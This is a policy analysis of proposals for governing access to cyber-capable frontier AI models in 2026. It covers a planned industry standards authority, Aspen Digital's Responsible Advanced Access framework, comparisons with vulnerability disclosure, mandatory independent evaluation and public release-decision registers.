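On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed a US standards body for the most advanced models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that regulates US brokers, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal, TechCentral reports. Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

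OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so by the end of the month they had decided to go ahead without that oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the new body's tentative name and reported scope.

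| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The companies' September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | The Securities and Exchange Commission | The US government | None |
| Who takes part | Nearly all brokers that deal with the public, by law | Developers of frontier models, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the US | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders; no duty on others |
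| Work | Writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes violations | Tests models for cyber, biological and agent risks, up to 30 days before release | Sets standards for testing, incident reports and outside auditors |
| Power to enforce | Fines and expulsion | A failed test would eventually keep a model off the US market | Not set out |

The September plan has no government supervisor or membership requirement, so it lacks much of what makes FINRA effective. A developer that disliked the new authority's standards could apparently just leave, whereas a broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also overturn FINRA's decisions.

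Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes them. Cohere competes with those companies, so he has an obvious interest, but his concern is fair because Google can afford expensive tests more easily than a smaller developer can. Hassabis's version addressed part of this concern with a mostly independent board, seats for open-source representatives and an exemption for start-ups. It is unclear whether the September plan keeps these provisions.

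Reports conflict on whether the authority has launched. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A body already testing models in early December would have been ahead of that schedule, so it is safest to treat the authority as still planned.

If the authority had existed in April, it could have checked Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview and perhaps published a comparison with OpenAI's models. It would not have changed the list of Glasswing partners, because its reported scope doesn't include deciding who gets access. Hassabis wants the standards to apply to every country, but his proposal leaves open how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

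### Responsible Advanced Access

The Aspen Digital essay that warned of gaps in coverage, market distortion and poor coordination also proposes a remedy called Responsible Advanced Access, which calls for a public framework that answers five questions. Anthropic had answers to most of them in April, but it had chosen those answers alone and published only some.

| Question | Aspen Digital's answer | Project Glasswing in April 2026 |
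|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations whose failure would harm security, the economy or the public, or whose technology would yield useful findings; applicants can see the criteria | Builders and maintainers of critical software, with no published entry requirements |
| What must participants do? | Handle the model securely, test in a structured way and share lessons with peers | Use the model on their own code and on open-source code |
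| How does access grow? | In phases, so that people can start fixing flaws before the capability spreads | About 50 organisations, with 150 more in June |
| Who coordinates? | Existing public–private bodies | Anthropic |
| Who sets the rules? | A public process, with clear terms and penalties | Anthropic |

The first answer would have made the most difference in April. A power company or a bank in Frankfurt could have read the criteria, applied and received a decision. Anthropic might also have noticed before June that its list included few operators of water or power systems. The phased approach would have changed very little, since Anthropic was already using one.

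Aspen Digital argues that the United States already has the authority to run such a scheme and only needs to use it. Its suggested coordinators include a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications and the councils for each infrastructure sector. These groups know their industries much better than Anthropic does. However, large companies are well represented, and two of the essay's four Comcast authors have held posts on the committee or the communications council. The councils do not represent volunteers who maintain free software or foreign companies such as German banks.

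Cost is another problem. An infrastructure operator that learns about hundreds of flaws has to pay to fix them sooner, and a developer has to pay for vetting and monitoring. The paper suggests that governments help, as some eventually did with vulnerability disclosure, by protecting participants from legal claims and sometimes paying for repairs.

Aspen Digital says none of this needs heavy regulation or a new licensing system. That makes the scheme easier to start, but developers can also ignore it more easily. If Anthropic had joined in April and OpenAI had not, a firm that failed to qualify with one could still have applied to the other under different rules.

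### Is access like vulnerability disclosure?

The proposal draws on the history of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the product's maker. In the early years, researchers sometimes posted flaws on public mailing lists without warning, makers sometimes denied them, and companies treated many researchers as criminals. A coordination centre opened at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, and similar centres and standards bodies gradually turned the practice into written rules. Aspen Digital argues that these rules sped up repairs because everyone knew what to expect.

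The comparison is helpful on procedure but much weaker on the choice of recipients.

| | Disclosing a flaw | Giving access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | Details of one known flaw | Lasting use of a tool that can find many unknown ones |
| Who should get it | The maker, who can fix it | Any of a very large number of defenders |
| What could go wrong | The maker leaks or ignores the report | The recipient attacks somebody else's system |
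| When it ends | When the fix is out or the deadline passes | When the developer withdraws access |
| Pressure to act | The finder can publish if the maker does nothing | An excluded organisation can only complain |

The main problem with sharing a cyber-capable model is choosing who receives it, and the usual rules for disclosing software flaws give almost no guidance on that choice. When a flaw is in Firefox, for example, the right recipient is obviously Mozilla, which makes the browser. A flaw also stops being dangerous once people install the fix, whereas a dishonest Glasswing partner could have kept finding new flaws for as long as it had the model.

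Security flaws that affect many makers at once are a closer match to the AI case. When researchers found the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in computer processors, Intel told a group of large technology companies months before the public learned of them in January 2018. Smaller cloud companies complained that Intel had left them to catch up. So even with an established disclosure practice, it is hard to decide who should hear first, and the choice tends to favour large companies.

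The practice works better for what models find. In December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies consulted technology companies, found no immediate and widespread threat, and urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption standards. IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026) reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, backed the advice without identifying the affected systems.

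This was ordinary disclosure in most respects, even though an encryption method may have no single maker who can repair it. The companies cooperated on a very sensitive matter without first agreeing on who should be able to use the models behind the discoveries. Their cooperation is encouraging for joint work on findings, but it gives little indication of whether they could agree on access.

The disclosure model also developed too slowly to simply copy. Its main international standard first appeared in 2014, about 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon centre opened, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models every two or three months in 2026. A neutral coordinator could still be worth copying. If one body had vetted security teams and every developer had accepted its decisions, Hugging Face could have proved who it was before the July attack rather than during it.

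### Favouring defenders on purpose

Differential access means shaping access so that defenders gain more than attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes three approaches for developers: promoting access to low-risk capabilities, managing access to riskier ones, and denying access to the most dangerous ones by default. Even under the strictest approach, some defenders get access so that they can prepare before attackers have something similar.

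Both April decisions fit this scheme. Anthropic denied access to Mythos Preview by default and made exceptions for defenders, while OpenAI managed access through tiers. Following the paper would therefore have changed little about either launch. It is of limited use as a common rule because two companies can follow it and still disagree about whether to admit fifty organisations or several thousand people.

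The idea is more useful for deciding what kind of help to give. Meserole expects small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government to be hit especially hard, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled criminals would once have ignored. A small water company with no security team would gain very little from access to Mythos Preview. It would gain more if its software supplier had the model, or if somebody sent it a tested fix.

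Anthropic's April funding was mostly credits for using the model. If the aim was to help defenders more than attackers, giving a larger share to people who write and check fixes would probably have been better value. Money for fixes is almost useless to an attacker, and open-source maintainers fell behind on fixes.

### Mandatory independent evaluation

Several governments and at least one developer want laws requiring outsiders to test AI models. Amodei's September proposal begins with evaluators from organisations such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. According to Holland & Knight, these evaluators would work inside a developer with access much like an employee's.

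Anthropic also gave US lawmakers a draft bill that would require developers to test their models, publish findings and admit independent evaluators. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

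Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate for independent evaluation, rapid incident reports and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law yet, nor a definition of which models it would cover. In Britain, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

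Compulsory evaluation would have added less in April than one might expect, because AISI tested Mythos Preview that month anyway and OpenAI let the British and American institutes evaluate GPT-5.4-Cyber. The main gain would have been a report, based on the same tests of both companies' models, that neither company could refuse. Evaluators could also have checked Anthropic's judgement that its safeguards were not ready for a general release. Such a report would have been far more valuable in June, because the US government withdrew Fable 5 that month without publishing any evidence about the bypass that worried it.

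The blocking power in Anthropic's bill would probably not have been used in April, since Anthropic had already decided against a general release. It may also be poorly suited to much of the harm a cyber-capable model could do. A thousand ransomware attacks costing $500,000 each would total only half the $1 billion limit, and it would be hard to show in advance that one model would cause them.

A mandatory test would have left companies to decide how many defenders to trust with a model, because an evaluation can measure only what the model can do and how easily people get past its safeguards.

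### Published decision registers

A developer could keep a public register of its release decisions without waiting for a law, a standards body or its rivals. Each entry would give the model, the date, the groups that can apply, the channels, the reasons, and the date when the company will review the decision. The register would also show how many applications the company had accepted and refused, by type of applicant.

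Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of this, but scatter it across announcements, help pages and application forms. A register would have helped outsiders in April more than most of the other proposals would have. Banks, for example, would have known whether they could apply for Mythos Preview. Outsiders could also have learned from a review date that Anthropic might soon release a similar model to the public, as it did in June.

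If the register named partners, attackers would know whose accounts to steal, and customers who want their security work kept private would lose that privacy. The register could avoid both problems by reporting totals by category, such as "regional hospitals: 40 applied, 12 accepted". Very small categories might still identify someone, so the company would have to merge them.

A company could also fill its register with vague reasons, and outsiders could not check the totals themselves. An auditor could check them against the company's records, and the planned Standards Authority might be able to certify such an auditor. Competition law should cause little trouble, because each developer would still make its own decisions and would publish them for customers rather than negotiate them with a rival.

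A register would let people compare the two companies on more than their announcements. If both had kept registers since February, we would know how many hospitals asked for a cyber-capable model in 2026, how many got one, and how long they waited. But a register doesn't force a company to admit anyone, so a hospital that Anthropic refused would still have no access.
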